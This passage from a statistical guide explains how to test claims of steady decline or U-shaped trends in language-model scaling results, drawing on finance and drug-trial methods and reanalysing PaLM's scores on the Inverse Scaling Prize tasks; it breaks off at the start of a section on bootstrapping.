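The power of the Cochran-Armitage test depends on the shape of the trend. In a calculation for five models with 500 independent answers each, true accuracy falls steadily from 62 per cent for the smallest model to 54 per cent for the largest. The two-sided Cochran-Armitage test then has 82 per cent power, and the unordered chi-squared test has 62 per cent. If true accuracy is instead 59.4 per cent for the four smaller models and 52.3 per cent for the largest, the variance between models is the same. The unordered test still has 62 per cent power, but the Cochran-Armitage test has 53 per cent.

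*A Survival-Adjusted Quantal-Response Test for Analysis of Tumor Incidence Rates* compares a test based on isotonic regression with the standard trend test of the US National Toxicology Program. In simulations, the isotonic test did better when tumour rates rose nonlinearly with dose, but it could have less power when the rise was linear.

Altunkaynak and Gamgam ran 10,000 simulations for each of many designs, using continuous measurements instead of right-or-wrong answers. These are some of their results for four groups averaging ten observations each:

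| True pattern and group sizes | Jonckheere-Terpstra | Modified version | Terpstra-Magel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal groups | 96 | 98 | 92 |
| Convex, equal groups | 62 | 64 | 47 |
| Convex, last group much larger | 89 | 85 | 42 |

*Power in per cent. The modified version gives more weight to pairs of groups that are further apart.*

The first two tests differ little. Terpstra-Magel, which counts only sets in perfect order, loses much more power when the change is uneven. A direction claim doesn't require perfect order, so a researcher who wants to support one has no reason to demand it from a test.

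Some studies summarise each group and then fit a line to the summaries, much as a scaling regression does. Brownstein and Cai (2019), in *Tests of trend between disease outcomes and ordinal covariates*, simulated ten versions of this method. Eight kept false positives under control, and their ranking by power depended on the shape of the true relation. The two that failed both forced the line through the reference group, which treats a noisy estimate as exact. Forcing a scaling trend through the smallest model's score would be the same mistake.

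### One large step can be enough

All these tests reject the hypothesis that accuracy is equal at every size, which can be false in many ways. If the four smaller models each get 300 of 500 questions right and the largest gets 260, Bartholomew's one-sided p-value is 0.003, half its value in the running example, even though accuracy drops only at the largest size. The result in the running example also depends heavily on its last point. Without the 10-billion model, the two-sided Cochran-Armitage p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.13.

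A trend can be significant even when the scores do not mostly move in one direction. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) explains that a trend test in effect examines one weighted combination of the group averages. Many irregular patterns can move that combination away from zero.

*LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting errors in text written by language models, used the Cochran-Armitage test to see whether one type of error became more common over four levels of nesting. Qwen3-7B's error rates were 53.7, 13.2, 47.0 and 52.6 per cent. The test found a significant positive trend (z = 3.20, p = 0.001), although the rate was highest at the simplest level. The trend is positive because the rise from 13.2 to 47.0 outweighs the slight decline between the first and last levels. The paper describes a positive z as meaning that errors increase monotonically,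 which these rates contradict. If the model's 2,160 prompts were divided equally among the levels, the chi-squared statistic is about 245, and the linear trend accounts for only 10 of it. The large remainder shows that a straight line describes the rates badly.

Bartholomew's approach, described in *Testing order restrictions in contingency tables* (2014), splits the test statistic into two parts. One measures the evidence for order over equality, and the other measures the evidence for any other pattern over order. In the running example, the unordered statistic of 9.44 divides into 9.34 and 0.10. The 0.10 comes from the reversal between 57 and 58 per cent and has a p-value of about 0.95, so the reversal is not evidence for or against a decline at every step.

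*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests whether language models' preferences change consistently as one detail of a choice goes through seven levels. For each model, it reports the share of comparisons with a significant Jonckheere-Terpstra trend and, separately, the share in which the choice probability never falls from one level to the next. Scaling papers could easily report overall trends and step-by-step changes separately too.

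### Questions are not models

The tests on individual answers treat the trained models as fixed and the questions as the sample. The p-value of 0.00005 from Page's test is therefore strong evidence about these five models, but it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

Suppose that size has no effect on average but the true scores of training runs vary. A test that counts only item noise will then find too many trends. These are the false-positive rates of nominal 5 per cent two-sided tests on five sizes with one run each:

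| Standard deviation between runs (points) | Cochran-Armitage, 500 questions | Page, 500 questions, correlation 0.5 | Cochran-Armitage, 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 26 |
| 2 | 15 | 23 | 52 |
| 4 | 34 | 48 | 74 |

*Per cent. Accuracy is near 58 per cent and the run noise is normal and equal at every size.*

The more precisely a test measures the five models, the worse it tests the recipe. With 5,000 questions and run noise of 2 points, it finds a significant trend more than half the time when size has no effect. The differences it detects between the trained models are real, but it is a mistake to attribute them to size.

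This is easy to overlook in very large data sets. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), a study of dialect bias, has 436,800 scores, but they come from 260 sets of sentences and ten models. The paper acknowledges that its tests treat related observations as independent and that small effects become statistically significant with this many scores. It therefore relies on effect sizes and agreement between models, and bases no claim on p-values alone.

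Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, gives enough detail to examine one trend in several different samples. In the study, teams of AI agents looked for contradictions in long documents, including clean documents used to measure false alarms. Five configurations of Anthropic models, ordered by generation, raised at least one false alarm in 1, 1, 3, 4 and 6 of 24 runs (a run is one review of a document).

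Each review could produce up to four false alarms. Counting each possible false alarm separately gives 96 observations per configuration and a Cochran-Armitage p-value of 0.0009, while counting each review once gives a p-value of 0.011. Fukui reports both, and the second is safer because errors within one review are likely to be related. Both calculations treat the models as fixed. If we treat the configurations as the sample instead, the five counts can appear in 60 distinct orders, and the two-sided p-value is 2/60, or 0.033. But the last two configurations are the same model with extended reasoning switched off and on. Keeping only one of them leaves four models, two of them tied, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is then 2/12, or 0.17.

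## What would show that scores move the same way at every step?

To show that scores move the same way at every step, a test must reject a null hypothesis that covers every way the claim could be false. Tests for ordered groups aren't enough, because a single large drop can make them significant even if scores don't fall at the other steps.

Let δ be the true fall in accuracy from one size to the next, so that a rise makes δ negative. The running example has four such steps, and a researcher could choose any of three null hypotheses about them:

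| Null hypothesis | Condition | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Every δ is zero | Accuracy differs between some sizes |
| A trend in the opposite direction, or none | Every δ is zero or negative | Accuracy falls in at least one step |
| Any failure of a strict decline | At least one δ is zero or negative | Accuracy falls at every step |

The one-sided Cochran-Armitage test rejects "no change" in the running example with a p-value of 0.002. It also rejects a rising trend, since a decline this steep is even less likely when true accuracy rises than when it is flat. But neither result rules out a real rise between 1 and 3 billion parameters.

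### Patton and Timmermann's test

Financial economists face the same problem with portfolios. A stock's beta measures how strongly its returns move with the market, and a standard theory, the capital asset pricing model, predicts that stocks with higher betas earn more on average. Researchers often sort stocks into ten portfolios by beta and compare the average returns of the top and bottom ones, which ignores the eight in between. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Monotonicity in asset returns*, proposed a test that uses all ten:

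1. Calculate the difference in average return between each portfolio and the next, and divide it by its standard error.
2. Take the smallest of these differences. If it is positive, they all are.
3. Resample the months of data many times (a bootstrap), using the same months for every portfolio, and subtract the observed differences so that the resampled data represent portfolios with equal expected returns.
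4. Count how often the smallest resampled difference is at least as large as the observed one. This share is the p-value.

The test often disagrees with a comparison of the two ends. These are some of the results for US stocks and Treasury bills, from samples that start in 1963 or 1964:

| Sorted by | p-value, top against bottom | p-value, smallest step |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of book value to market value | 0.005 | below 0.001 |
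| Return over the past year (momentum) | below 0.001 | 0.29 |
| Return over the past month | 0.009 | 0.26 |
| Time to maturity (Treasury bills) | 0.008 | 0.95 |
| Beta | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Momentum has by far the widest gap between top and bottom, with returns of 1.65 per cent a month at the top and 0.18 at the bottom, but returns dip partway up. With data going back to 1927, the p-value for momentum drops to 0.002.

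The result for beta is strange because the test rejected its null hypothesis even though average returns fell in five of the nine steps between portfolios. Patton and Timmermann took the rejection as strong evidence that returns rise with beta throughout, and they point out that none of the declines was particularly large.

### What the test assumes

Romano and Wolf (2013), in *Testing for monotonicity in expected asset returns*, object that the test assumes what it is supposed to establish. Its null hypothesis is that returns are flat or falling at every step, and its alternative is that they rise at every step. Neither covers returns that rise at some steps and are flat or falling at others. If a researcher already knows that the relation is monotonic, the test can determine its direction. Otherwise, a rejection may mean only that returns rise at one or more steps.

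The error comes from the cut-off for significance. When all the portfolios have equal expected returns, the smallest of several noisy differences is usually well below zero, so a value near zero already looks surprisingly high. Now suppose that all the true steps are steep except one, which is flat. The smallest difference is then just the noise in the flat step, and it exceeds a cut-off near zero about half the time. For N steps with uncorrelated errors and a nominal false-positive rate of α, Romano and Wolf show that the actual rate can reach

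α^(1/N),

which is 47 per cent for four steps and 74 per cent for ten.

Their simulations had ten steps and 120 observations. When nine steps rose and one was flat, the test falsely found a strict rise up to about 70 per cent of the time if errors were independent. When half the steps rose and the other half fell by a tenth as much, the rate still reached 15 per cent. Patton and Timmermann's own simulations had shown few false positives, but every non-monotonic pattern they tried included a real decline, which became easier to detect as the pattern got steeper.

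The problem is slightly worse for a scaling plot, because neighbouring steps share a model. If the 1-billion-parameter model scores too low by luck, the step before it looks too steep and the step after it too shallow. With five equally noisy models, this negative correlation puts the 5 per cent cut-off below zero, at −0.27 standard errors. Scores can therefore pass the test for a decline at every step even when one plotted score goes up. If three true steps are steep and one is flat, they wrongly pass 61 per cent of the time. In the same situation, the Inverse Scaling Prize's grand prize rule, which requires the plotted scores to fall at every step, would be wrong 50 per cent of the time.

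If the correlation between any two models' answers is 0.5 as before, Patton and Timmermann's test gives a p-value of 0.11 in the running example. With the same percentages from only 100 questions, the p-value would be 0.03. Less data makes the evidence look stronger because the one-point rise is smaller relative to the noise.

### Every step must pass on its own

Romano and Wolf offer three replacements, which all use the null hypothesis that at least one step fails but set the cut-off differently. The first treats the observed steps as the true ones, except for a single step set to zero, and it still gave somewhat too many false positives in simulations. The second uses upper confidence limits for the steps instead of the observed values. The third, and simplest, assumes the worst case, in which one step is flat and all the others are so steep that they are certain to pass. Only the flat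 step can then prevent a false positive, so the cut-off is the ordinary one for a single one-sided test, 1.645 standard errors in large samples. The second and third methods controlled false positives and performed almost identically, and Romano and Wolf recommend the third.

The claim that scores move the same way at every step falls under the intersection-union rule. A researcher tests each step at the 5 per cent level and makes the claim only if every test is significant. The overall p-value is the largest of the individual ones.

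This rule needs no correction for multiple testing. If the every-step claim is false, at least one step is flat or goes the wrong way, and the claim passes only if the test of that step gives a false positive. The chance of this is at most 5 per cent, however many other steps there are. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) explains that when all the tests must reject, there is only one way to succeed, so a researcher can't benefit from a lucky combination. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (2014), Berger contrasts this with cases where any one significant result would be enough, which do need a correction. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials*, a drug trial that has to succeed on both of two outcomes also needs no adjustment, but it is more likely to miss a real effect.

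Here is the rule applied to the running example, again with a correlation of 0.5:

| Step (billions of parameters) | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in standard errors | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.09 |
| 1 to 3 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 to 10 | 5 | 2.3 | 0.01 |

The overall p-value is 0.67, far too high to support the claim that scores fall at every step. The rise at the 3-billion model is enough to make the claim fail. If that model had scored 56 per cent instead of 58, scores would fall at every step, but none of the four falls would be significant. Dropping the model doesn't help, because the first two steps still fail the test. Romano and Wolf also warn that choosing the number of groups after looking at the data would invalidate the test.

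Manek's three Gemma 2 models pass the test. They scored 77, 61 and 51 per cent on 400 questions. If we treat their answers as independent, the two falls are 5.0 and 2.9 standard errors, and the overall p-value is 0.002.

### The cost in power

Requiring a significant change at every step misses many real trends. If true accuracy in the running example falls by exactly two points at each step, each step has a 23 per cent chance of being significant, and the chance that all four are significant is below 0.3 per cent. The Cochran-Armitage test had 82 per cent power for the same total decline of eight points, even with independent answers.

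In Romano and Wolf's simulations, their two safe tests had slightly less than 5 per cent power with ten steps of 0.2 standard deviations, and almost 100 per cent with five steps of twice that size. Using fewer groups makes each step larger and easier to establish, but it also weakens the claim, since a reversal could be hidden between the remaining groups.

Their analysis of real returns gives an idea of what the safer cut-off costs in practice. They sorted stocks into five portfolios by the previous month's return, separately for small, mid-size and large firms, using monthly data from 1927 to 2010. Average returns fell at every step in all three cases:

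| Firms | Smallest step (standard errors) | Patton-Timmermann cut-off | Safer cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.02 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| Mid-size | 1.33 | 0.13 | 1.67 |
| Large | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1.88 |

The two methods disagree only about mid-size firms. Only someone who is sure in advance that the relation is monotonic can accept the decline there.

A different test can recover some of the lost power. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, constructed one for claims of this type that has more power than the standard likelihood-ratio test at the same false-positive rate. However, Romano and Wolf prove, for normally distributed estimates, that their simple rule is the most powerful rule that never turns a positive result negative when the evidence gets stronger at every step. Any test with more power than theirs must sometimes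 do this, which would be hard to defend in a paper.

These calculations for the running example cover only item noise. For a claim about the recipe, the standard error of each step must also include run noise. If training runs at each size vary with a standard deviation of 2 points and there is one run per size, adding questions can't reduce the standard error of a step below 2.8 points. A fall of less than 4.7 points between neighbouring sizes then can't be significant, and only one step in the running example is larger.

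### Monotonicity as the null hypothesis

Some tests reverse the hypotheses, so the null is that accuracy never rises from one size to the next. Patton and Timmermann compare their method with a test of this kind by the economist Frank Wolak, which measures how much worse a curve fits the data when it isn't allowed to reverse. The previous section's comparison of the running example with its isotonic fit was also a test of this kind, and it gave a statistic of 0.10 and a p-value of about 0.95.

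The 0.95 means only that a one-point rise is unremarkable on a test of 500 questions, which is not strong support for a steady decline. If the true rise between 1 and 3 billion parameters were three points, a one-sided test of that step alone would miss it 61 per cent of the time with 500 questions and 85 per cent of the time with 100. A researcher who treats non-rejection as confirmation is therefore more likely to "confirm" monotonicity with a shorter test.

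A flat line also satisfies this null hypothesis. Wolak's test never rejected a monotonic relation in Patton and Timmermann's eight sets of portfolios sorted by characteristics other than beta, including the set sorted by dividend yield, where even the top and bottom portfolios didn't differ significantly. In simulations of a pattern that alternately rose and fell, the test rejected monotonicity 6, 21 and 81 per cent of the time when the steps were 2, 5 and 10 hundredths of a percentage point a month, respectively.

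A rejection, by contrast, is evidence of a real reversal, so this is the right test for someone who wants to challenge a published claim of steady decline. However, it may not locate the reversal. *Gaining power in multiple testing of interval hypotheses via conditionalization* (2018) notes that isotonic regression doesn't identify which pairs of groups break the order, while separate one-sided tests of each pair can. These tests need a correction for multiple comparisons, since any of the ten pairs in the running example could produce a false alarm.

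Patton and Timmermann suggest looking at both types of test when it isn't clear which hypothesis should be the null. In the running example, the data are too noisy to establish either a fall at every step or its opposite, a rise at one or more steps.

### A margin for negligible reversals

The every-step claim is often stricter than anyone needs. A true rise of a tenth of a point between two sizes would make it false, though hardly anyone would care. A more useful claim is that no step goes the wrong way by more than some small margin, m, chosen before seeing the scores. The null hypothesis is then that at least one step rises by m points or more, and the researcher can reject it if

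(observed fall + m) / standard error > 1.645

at every step. This is the intersection-union rule again, so it needs no correction.

Drug regulators use margins in a similar way. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts two formulations of a drug as equivalent if a 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of their geometric means lies between 80 and 125 per cent. The company has to show that any difference is small, because failing to find a difference doesn't establish equivalence.

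In the running example, the smallest margin that would pass is 4.6 points, set by the step from 1 to 3 billion parameters. Few readers would call that negligible, since it is more than twice the average fall per step. A researcher who hadn't chosen a margin in advance could still validly report, with 95 per cent confidence, that the score rises by no more than 4.6 points at any step between these five models. But calling anything under 5 points negligible after seeing this result would defeat the purpose of a margin.

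With the same percentages on 5,000 questions, the bound would shrink to just over 2 points. It can't fall below 1 point while the observed rise stays at 1, so more questions would never let these scores pass with a margin of half a point.

A margin doesn't establish a decline by itself, because accuracy that rose by one point at each of the four steps would satisfy a margin of 2 points. The researcher has to combine the margin with a claim about direction, for example "accuracy tends to fall over this range, and no step rises by 2 points or more". Each part must be significant at the 5 per cent level. In the running example, only the first part is.

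For a claim about the recipe, the bound must also allow for noise between runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the data in the running example can rule out only rises of more than about 7 points, which is most of the size of the 9-point decline from the smallest model to the largest.

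## What does it take to claim a U-shape?

Suppose the developer in the running example adds a sixth model, with 30 billion parameters, and it scores 57 per cent on the same 500 questions. The six scores are now 62, 60, 57, 58, 53 and 57, and many people would call the plot U-shaped. They would be claiming both that accuracy really falls from the smallest model to some turning point and that it really rises from there to the largest model.

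Under the intersection-union rule from the previous section, a researcher can claim a U-shape only if separate one-sided tests of the fall and the rise are both significant. The overall p-value is the larger of the two tests' p-values. Small reversals within either arm of the U don't matter.

The fall from 62 to 53 per cent is 2.9 standard errors if we treat the models' answers as independent. The rise from 53 to 57 is only 1.3 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.10, so the data do not establish a U-shape.

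### The lowest score is partly bad luck

If the correlation between any two models' answers is 0.5, as before, the rise is 1.8 standard errors in a paired comparison, with a p-value of 0.036. That would be significant if the researcher had named 10 billion parameters as the turning point before seeing the scores. But most people choose the turning point by looking for the lowest score, and the lowest of several noisy scores is usually below that model's true score.

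Suppose true accuracy falls steeply up to 1 billion parameters and is then identical at 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion. With independent answers, the lowest measured score among the 1, 3 and 10 billion models is on average 1.9 points below the true value, so the plot tends to show a rise to the last model when there isn't one. A nominal 5 per cent test of that rise gives a false positive 12 per cent of the time. To bring the rate back to 5 per cent, the rise has to exceed 2.06 standard errors instead of 1.645. The corrected p-value for the running example is 0.09, even with pairing.

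A researcher can avoid the correction by taking the turning point from another model family, or by choosing it on half of the questions and testing the rise on the other half. But splitting the questions addresses only item noise. If the 10-billion model came from an unlucky training run, it will score badly on both halves. If run noise is 2 points, the rise is only 1.1 standard errors with pairing, and the best remedy is to train that size again.

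### Why a significant quadratic term is not enough

The usual test for a U-shape in economics and psychology fits a quadratic curve,

score = a + bx + cx²,

where x would be the logarithm of model size in a scaling study. If c is positive and significant, researchers often report a U-shape, sometimes after checking that the curve's lowest point lies within the data. But a positive c means only that the curve bends upwards, and a score that falls and then levels off also bends upwards.

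*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) gives the example of y = log(x), which always rises, but ever more slowly. A quadratic that rises at a slowing rate must eventually fall, so in realistic conditions the usual quadratic test wrongly classifies the logarithm as an inverted U every time.

The error arises because data in one part of the range affect the fitted curve in another. In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) reanalysed a study of 188 workers which had concluded that creativity was highest among moderate users of generative AI. Creativity rose steeply with AI use among the lightest users, and the trend was flatter after that. The quadratic could fit both sections only by turning down among the heaviest users. When Simonsohn removed the lightest users, the downturn disappeared, although the data on the heaviest users were unchanged.

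A scaling plot can mislead in the same way. On a two-choice test, accuracy might fall towards the 50 per cent expected from guessing, with each step up in model size halving the remaining distance: 62, 56, 53, 51.5, 50.75 and 50.4 per cent. These true scores never rise, but the best-fitting quadratic reaches its minimum between the fifth and sixth models and is rising by 1.2 points per step at the largest model.

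### Testing the slope at both ends

Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, adapted a test by the statistician Sasabuchi that improves on the usual practice. It checks the slope of the fitted curve at each end of the data. If x_L and x_H are the smallest and largest values of x, a U-shape requires

b + 2cx_L < 0 and b + 2cx_H > 0.

Each condition gets an ordinary one-sided t-test, and both tests must be significant. Equivalently, a 90 per cent confidence interval for the turning point must lie entirely within the range of the data, if the interval is calculated with Fieller's method. That method is exact for a ratio of two normally distributed estimates.

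Lind and Mehlum demonstrate the test on income and inequality in 29 countries, where the expected shape is an inverted U. The usual test, on the squared term, gives a t-value of 2.89. The downward slope at the highest incomes has a t-value of only 1.85 (p = 0.03), so the evidence for an inverted U is still significant, but weaker than the usual test indicates.

In the running example, the fitted quadratic reaches its lowest point at about 12 billion parameters, inside the range. The slope is −3.3 points per step at the smallest model (p = 0.08) and 0.7 at the largest (p = 0.36). The overall p-value is the larger of the two, 0.36.

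Lind and Mehlum thought that most published claims of U-shapes were on fairly safe ground. Simonsohn disagrees, and also objects that their test is valid only if the true relation is quadratic. The invented scores that level off at 50 per cent show the problem. If the test allows only for item noise, it wrongly detects a U-shape 15 per cent of the time with 500 questions per model and 99 per cent of the time with 20,000, because more questions reduce the noise but the fitted curve is still the wrong shape.

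### Two straight lines

Simonsohn's alternative is to split the data at a break point and fit a separate straight line to each side. The data support a U-shape if the lines slope in opposite directions and both slopes are significant. The true relation can be curved, because each slope estimates only the average trend on its side. The fit must allow a gap between the lines at the break point, because forcing them to meet there can produce many false U-shapes.

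When Nelson and Simonsohn first proposed this method in *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges* (2014), they split the data at the turning point of a fitted quadratic. They applied it to a study reporting that sports teams can have too much talent. The quadratic term had been significant in both basketball and soccer, but the decline at high levels of talent was significant only in basketball (p = 0.026, compared with p = 0.53 in soccer).

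In later simulations, Simonsohn found that this was the least powerful way to choose the break. Its replacement, the Robin Hood procedure, moves the break to give the weaker line more data and the stronger line less. A reader, Yair Heller, found a case, with more noise on the flat side of the break, in which the test gave about 20 per cent false positives. Simonsohn corrected this with robust standard errors, which do not assume equal noise everywhere.

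Neither refinement helps much with six averages. If we put the break between 3 and 10 billion parameters, the lines slope by −1.5 and +4 points per step, with two-sided p-values of 0.13 and 0.17. The second line passes exactly through its two points, so its standard error comes entirely from the scatter around the first line. If we move the break one model size to the left, the second line gains a third point and its slope changes to −0.5, so the U-shape disappears.

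### Umbrella tests

The Mack-Wolfe test comes from dose-finding, where a drug may help more as the dose increases until toxic effects take over. Statisticians call this pattern an umbrella, and turning the scores upside down makes it a U. For a known turning point, the test counts two kinds of pair:

1. pairs of models up to and including the turning point in which the larger model scores lower;
2. pairs from the turning point onwards in which the larger model scores higher.

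The test ignores pairs with one model on each side of the turning point. In the running example, with the turning point at 10 billion parameters, nine of the ten pairs in the first group and the only pair in the second fit the pattern. Of the 720 possible orderings of the six scores, 25 fit at least as well, which gives a p-value of 0.035.

If the turning point is unknown, the test estimates it from the data and compares the result with random orderings of the scores, estimating the turning point again for each one. With one score per size, the estimated turning point is the size with the lowest score. In the running example, 88 of the 720 orderings then fit a U-shape at least as well as the observed ordering, and the p-value rises to 0.12.

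The more serious weakness is the null hypothesis, which is that all the groups are equal, according to RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistics language R. As with other tests for ordered groups, rejecting that hypothesis doesn't establish every part of the pattern. Six scores that fall at every step would also match the U-shape in ten of the 11 pairs and get the same p-value of 0.035. A researcher should therefore pair the umbrella test with a separate test of the rise.

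### What each method needs

| Method | p-value in the running example | Fewest sizes with one average each |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests of fall and rise, unpaired | 0.10 | 3, if the number of questions is known |
| Slopes of a quadratic at both ends | 0.36 | 4 |
| Two lines, break before 10 billion | 0.17 | 5 |
| Mack-Wolfe, known turning point | 0.035 | 5 |
| Mack-Wolfe, unknown turning point | 0.12 | 6 |

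*The fewest sizes are those at which a significant result is possible at the 5 per cent level. The first p-value makes no correction for choosing the lowest score as the turning point.*

These minimums are low. A quadratic fitted to four averages leaves one degree of freedom, so each slope must be more than six standard errors from zero to be significant. A perfect U in four sizes has a Mack-Wolfe p-value of 1/8, even if the researcher knew the turning point in advance. If the turning point is unknown, a perfect U in six sizes is significant only if its lowest score is next to one of the ends.

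With answers to individual questions, researchers can run paired tests of the fall and the rise. They can also run an umbrella test that treats each question as a block, which Kim and Kim developed in 1992, according to *Proposed Nonparametric Tests for the Umbrella Alternative in a Mixed Design*. For a claim about the training recipe, though, the Mack-Wolfe test must use repeated training runs as its observations. O'Reilly's *Selected critical values for the null distribution of the peak-unknown Mack–Wolfe statistic* lists critical values for an unknown turning point, starting at two observations per group when there are four or more groups.

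More flexible methods need far more model sizes. *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships* (Kostyshak, 2017) measures how heavily the data must be smoothed before the fitted curve has no more than one valley and no peaks. The null hypothesis includes both U-shapes and monotonic trends, so failing to reject it is not evidence of a U-shape. *Testing Nonparametric Shape Restrictions* (Komarova and Hidalgo, 2020) also makes the U-shape the null hypothesis, and requires the turning point to be known or reliably estimated beforehand.

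Kostyshak also warns against requiring a significant difference between every pair of neighbouring groups. The true differences are small near the bottom of a U, where the trend changes direction, so the test is least likely to detect them there.

### PaLM and the Inverse Scaling Prize

The best-known U-shapes in language models come from Wei and colleagues, who tested Google's PaLM on the 11 winning tasks of the Inverse Scaling Prize in 2022. The largest PaLM model had about five times the training computation of any model in the contest. Using the contest's own prompts, Wei and colleagues labelled six tasks U-shaped, four inverse and one positive. These are the accuracies for the six U-shaped tasks, in per cent, with the number of questions from McKenzie and colleagues:

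| Task | Questions | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Rise from lowest score to 540B (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 300 | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 2.9 |
| Memo Trap | 936 | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 4.2 |
| Sig Figs | 20,897 | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 72 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 315 | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 24 |
| Resisting Correction | 7,344 | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 15 |
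| Modus Tollens | 1,236 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 63 |

*B = billion parameters. The standard errors treat all answers as independent.*

Item noise does not explain these rises. Even the weakest rise, on the negated questions of NeQA, exceeds the 1.92 standard errors needed after choosing the lower-scoring of two middle sizes. The figure for Modus Tollens, a logic task, is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the correct answer to every question is "Yes". McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model generally biased towards one answer would score close to 100 or 0 per cent. The 1,236 questions may therefore provide little more information than a handful would.

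Having so few models is a bigger problem. On NeQA, Memo Trap and Sig Figs (a rounding task), only the 540-billion-parameter model shows the rise. On the other three tasks, two models show the rise, but the fall depends entirely on the 1-billion-parameter model, which was trained on far less data than the others. Without that model, those three tasks show steady improvement, and the fall on Memo Trap shrinks to 2.5 points, or 1.2 standard errors. Only NeQA and Sig Figs still show both a significant fall and a significant rise.

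Each size was trained only once, so variation between runs could also matter. A standard deviation of about 4 points between runs would make the rises on NeQA, Memo Trap and Resisting Correction non-significant. The standard deviation would have to be 14 points for Sig Figs and 29 for Hindsight Neglect. There is no estimate of this variation for PaLM on these tasks. An average score can also be U-shaped simply because more runs fail at the middle sizes.

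Performance can also follow a U-shape without returning to the level of the small models. McKenzie and colleagues object that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA. They also did worse on Modus Tollens. The largest model beat the smallest only on Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a U-shape does not mean a task is solved.

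### The four tasks that stayed inverse

Redefine shows the clearest decline of the four inverse tasks. Its accuracy fell from 71.5 to 64.7, then 56.7, then 44.1 per cent. Each drop is more than 3.5 standard errors, so the decline passes the every-step test for these trained models.

The other three labels are less clear-cut. On Into the Unknown, which asks what new information would help answer a question, accuracy went from 50.4 to 49.6, 36.0 and 36.7 per cent. The final rise is only 0.4 standard errors, so a U-shape would have been hard to defend. On Pattern Matching Suppression, accuracy fell from 4.8 per cent to zero and stayed there until the largest size, where it was 0.1 per cent. Prompt Injection uses loss, where lower is better. Its loss rose from 0.3 to 1.8 and 2.2, then improved to 1.7, yet the label is inverse. We can't tell whether that improvement exceeds item noise without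 the losses on individual questions.

Wei and colleagues give no numerical rule for labeling trends, and with four model sizes a single score can change the label. An early version of their paper reported one U-shape too few because it accidentally swapped the 62-billion-parameter model's scores on Hindsight Neglect and NeQA.

The prompt can also change the label. When Wei and colleagues put one randomly chosen worked example before each Pattern Matching Suppression question, accuracy was 2.7, 1.4, 7.1 and 24.4 per cent, and they called the trend U-shaped. With the same worked example every time, accuracy was 2.8, 0.0, 0.2 and 0.2 per cent, and the label went back to inverse.

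### GPT-4 and later models

McKenzie and colleagues obtained results for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on five tasks and took the result for a sixth, Hindsight Neglect, from OpenAI's report. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) later ran nine of the tasks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3, varying how much each model reasoned before answering.

| Task | Label with PaLM | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 (2025) |
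|---|---|---|---|
| Modus Tollens | U-shaped | Near-perfect | Above 98 per cent |
| Hindsight Neglect | U-shaped | 100 per cent | Little change with more reasoning; mostly near-perfect |
| Memo Trap | U-shaped | Below chance | OpenAI models improved with more reasoning; Claude did worse with extended reasoning |
| Resisting Correction | U-shaped | – | All improved with more reasoning |
| NeQA | U-shaped | – | Flat |
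| Sig Figs | U-shaped | – | – |
| Into the Unknown | Inverse | Good | Flat |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | Inverse | Mixed | Claude improved with more reasoning |
| Redefine | Inverse | – | Claude improved with more reasoning; OpenAI models stable |
| Prompt Injection | Inverse | – | – |
| Repetitive Algebra | Positive | Near-perfect | Little change with more reasoning; mostly near-perfect |

The PaLM labels were a poor guide to GPT-4's results. GPT-4 did well on Into the Unknown, where PaLM had not recovered, but did worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap, where PaLM had recovered. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100 per cent with GPT-4. That would be a striking U-shape if all five models belonged to one family, but McKenzie and colleagues were unsure that they did, and had no figure for GPT-4's training computation.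 The rise again rests on one model, and this time the model's position on the size axis is unknown.

The 2025 results show that declines on several tasks eventually stopped. They can't establish a U-shape with model size, because the study varied the length of reasoning and compared three models from two developers.

Reasoning alone could account for much of the improvement. The Prize's method selected the answer option the model considered most probable, without letting it work through the problem. When Wei and colleagues gave the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model a worked example and had it write out its reasoning, its accuracy on NeQA rose from 40 to 89 per cent. The four PaLM sizes scored 53.7, 52.7, 69.3 and 89.0 per cent with reasoning, and Wei and colleagues labelled the trend positive.

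## What can a bootstrap tell you with only a few models?

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary if a researcher repeated the study. The researcher draws many new data sets from the original one, usually with replacement, so that some observations appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then repeats the analysis on each one to get a spread of results. The simplest confidence interval, called a percentile interval, runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that spread.

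The method needs no formula for the standard error, which makes it popular for fitted curves. But it measures only the variation that comes from whatever the researcher resamples. A scaling study offers four choices:

| What the researcher resamples | Uncertainty it measures | What it misses |
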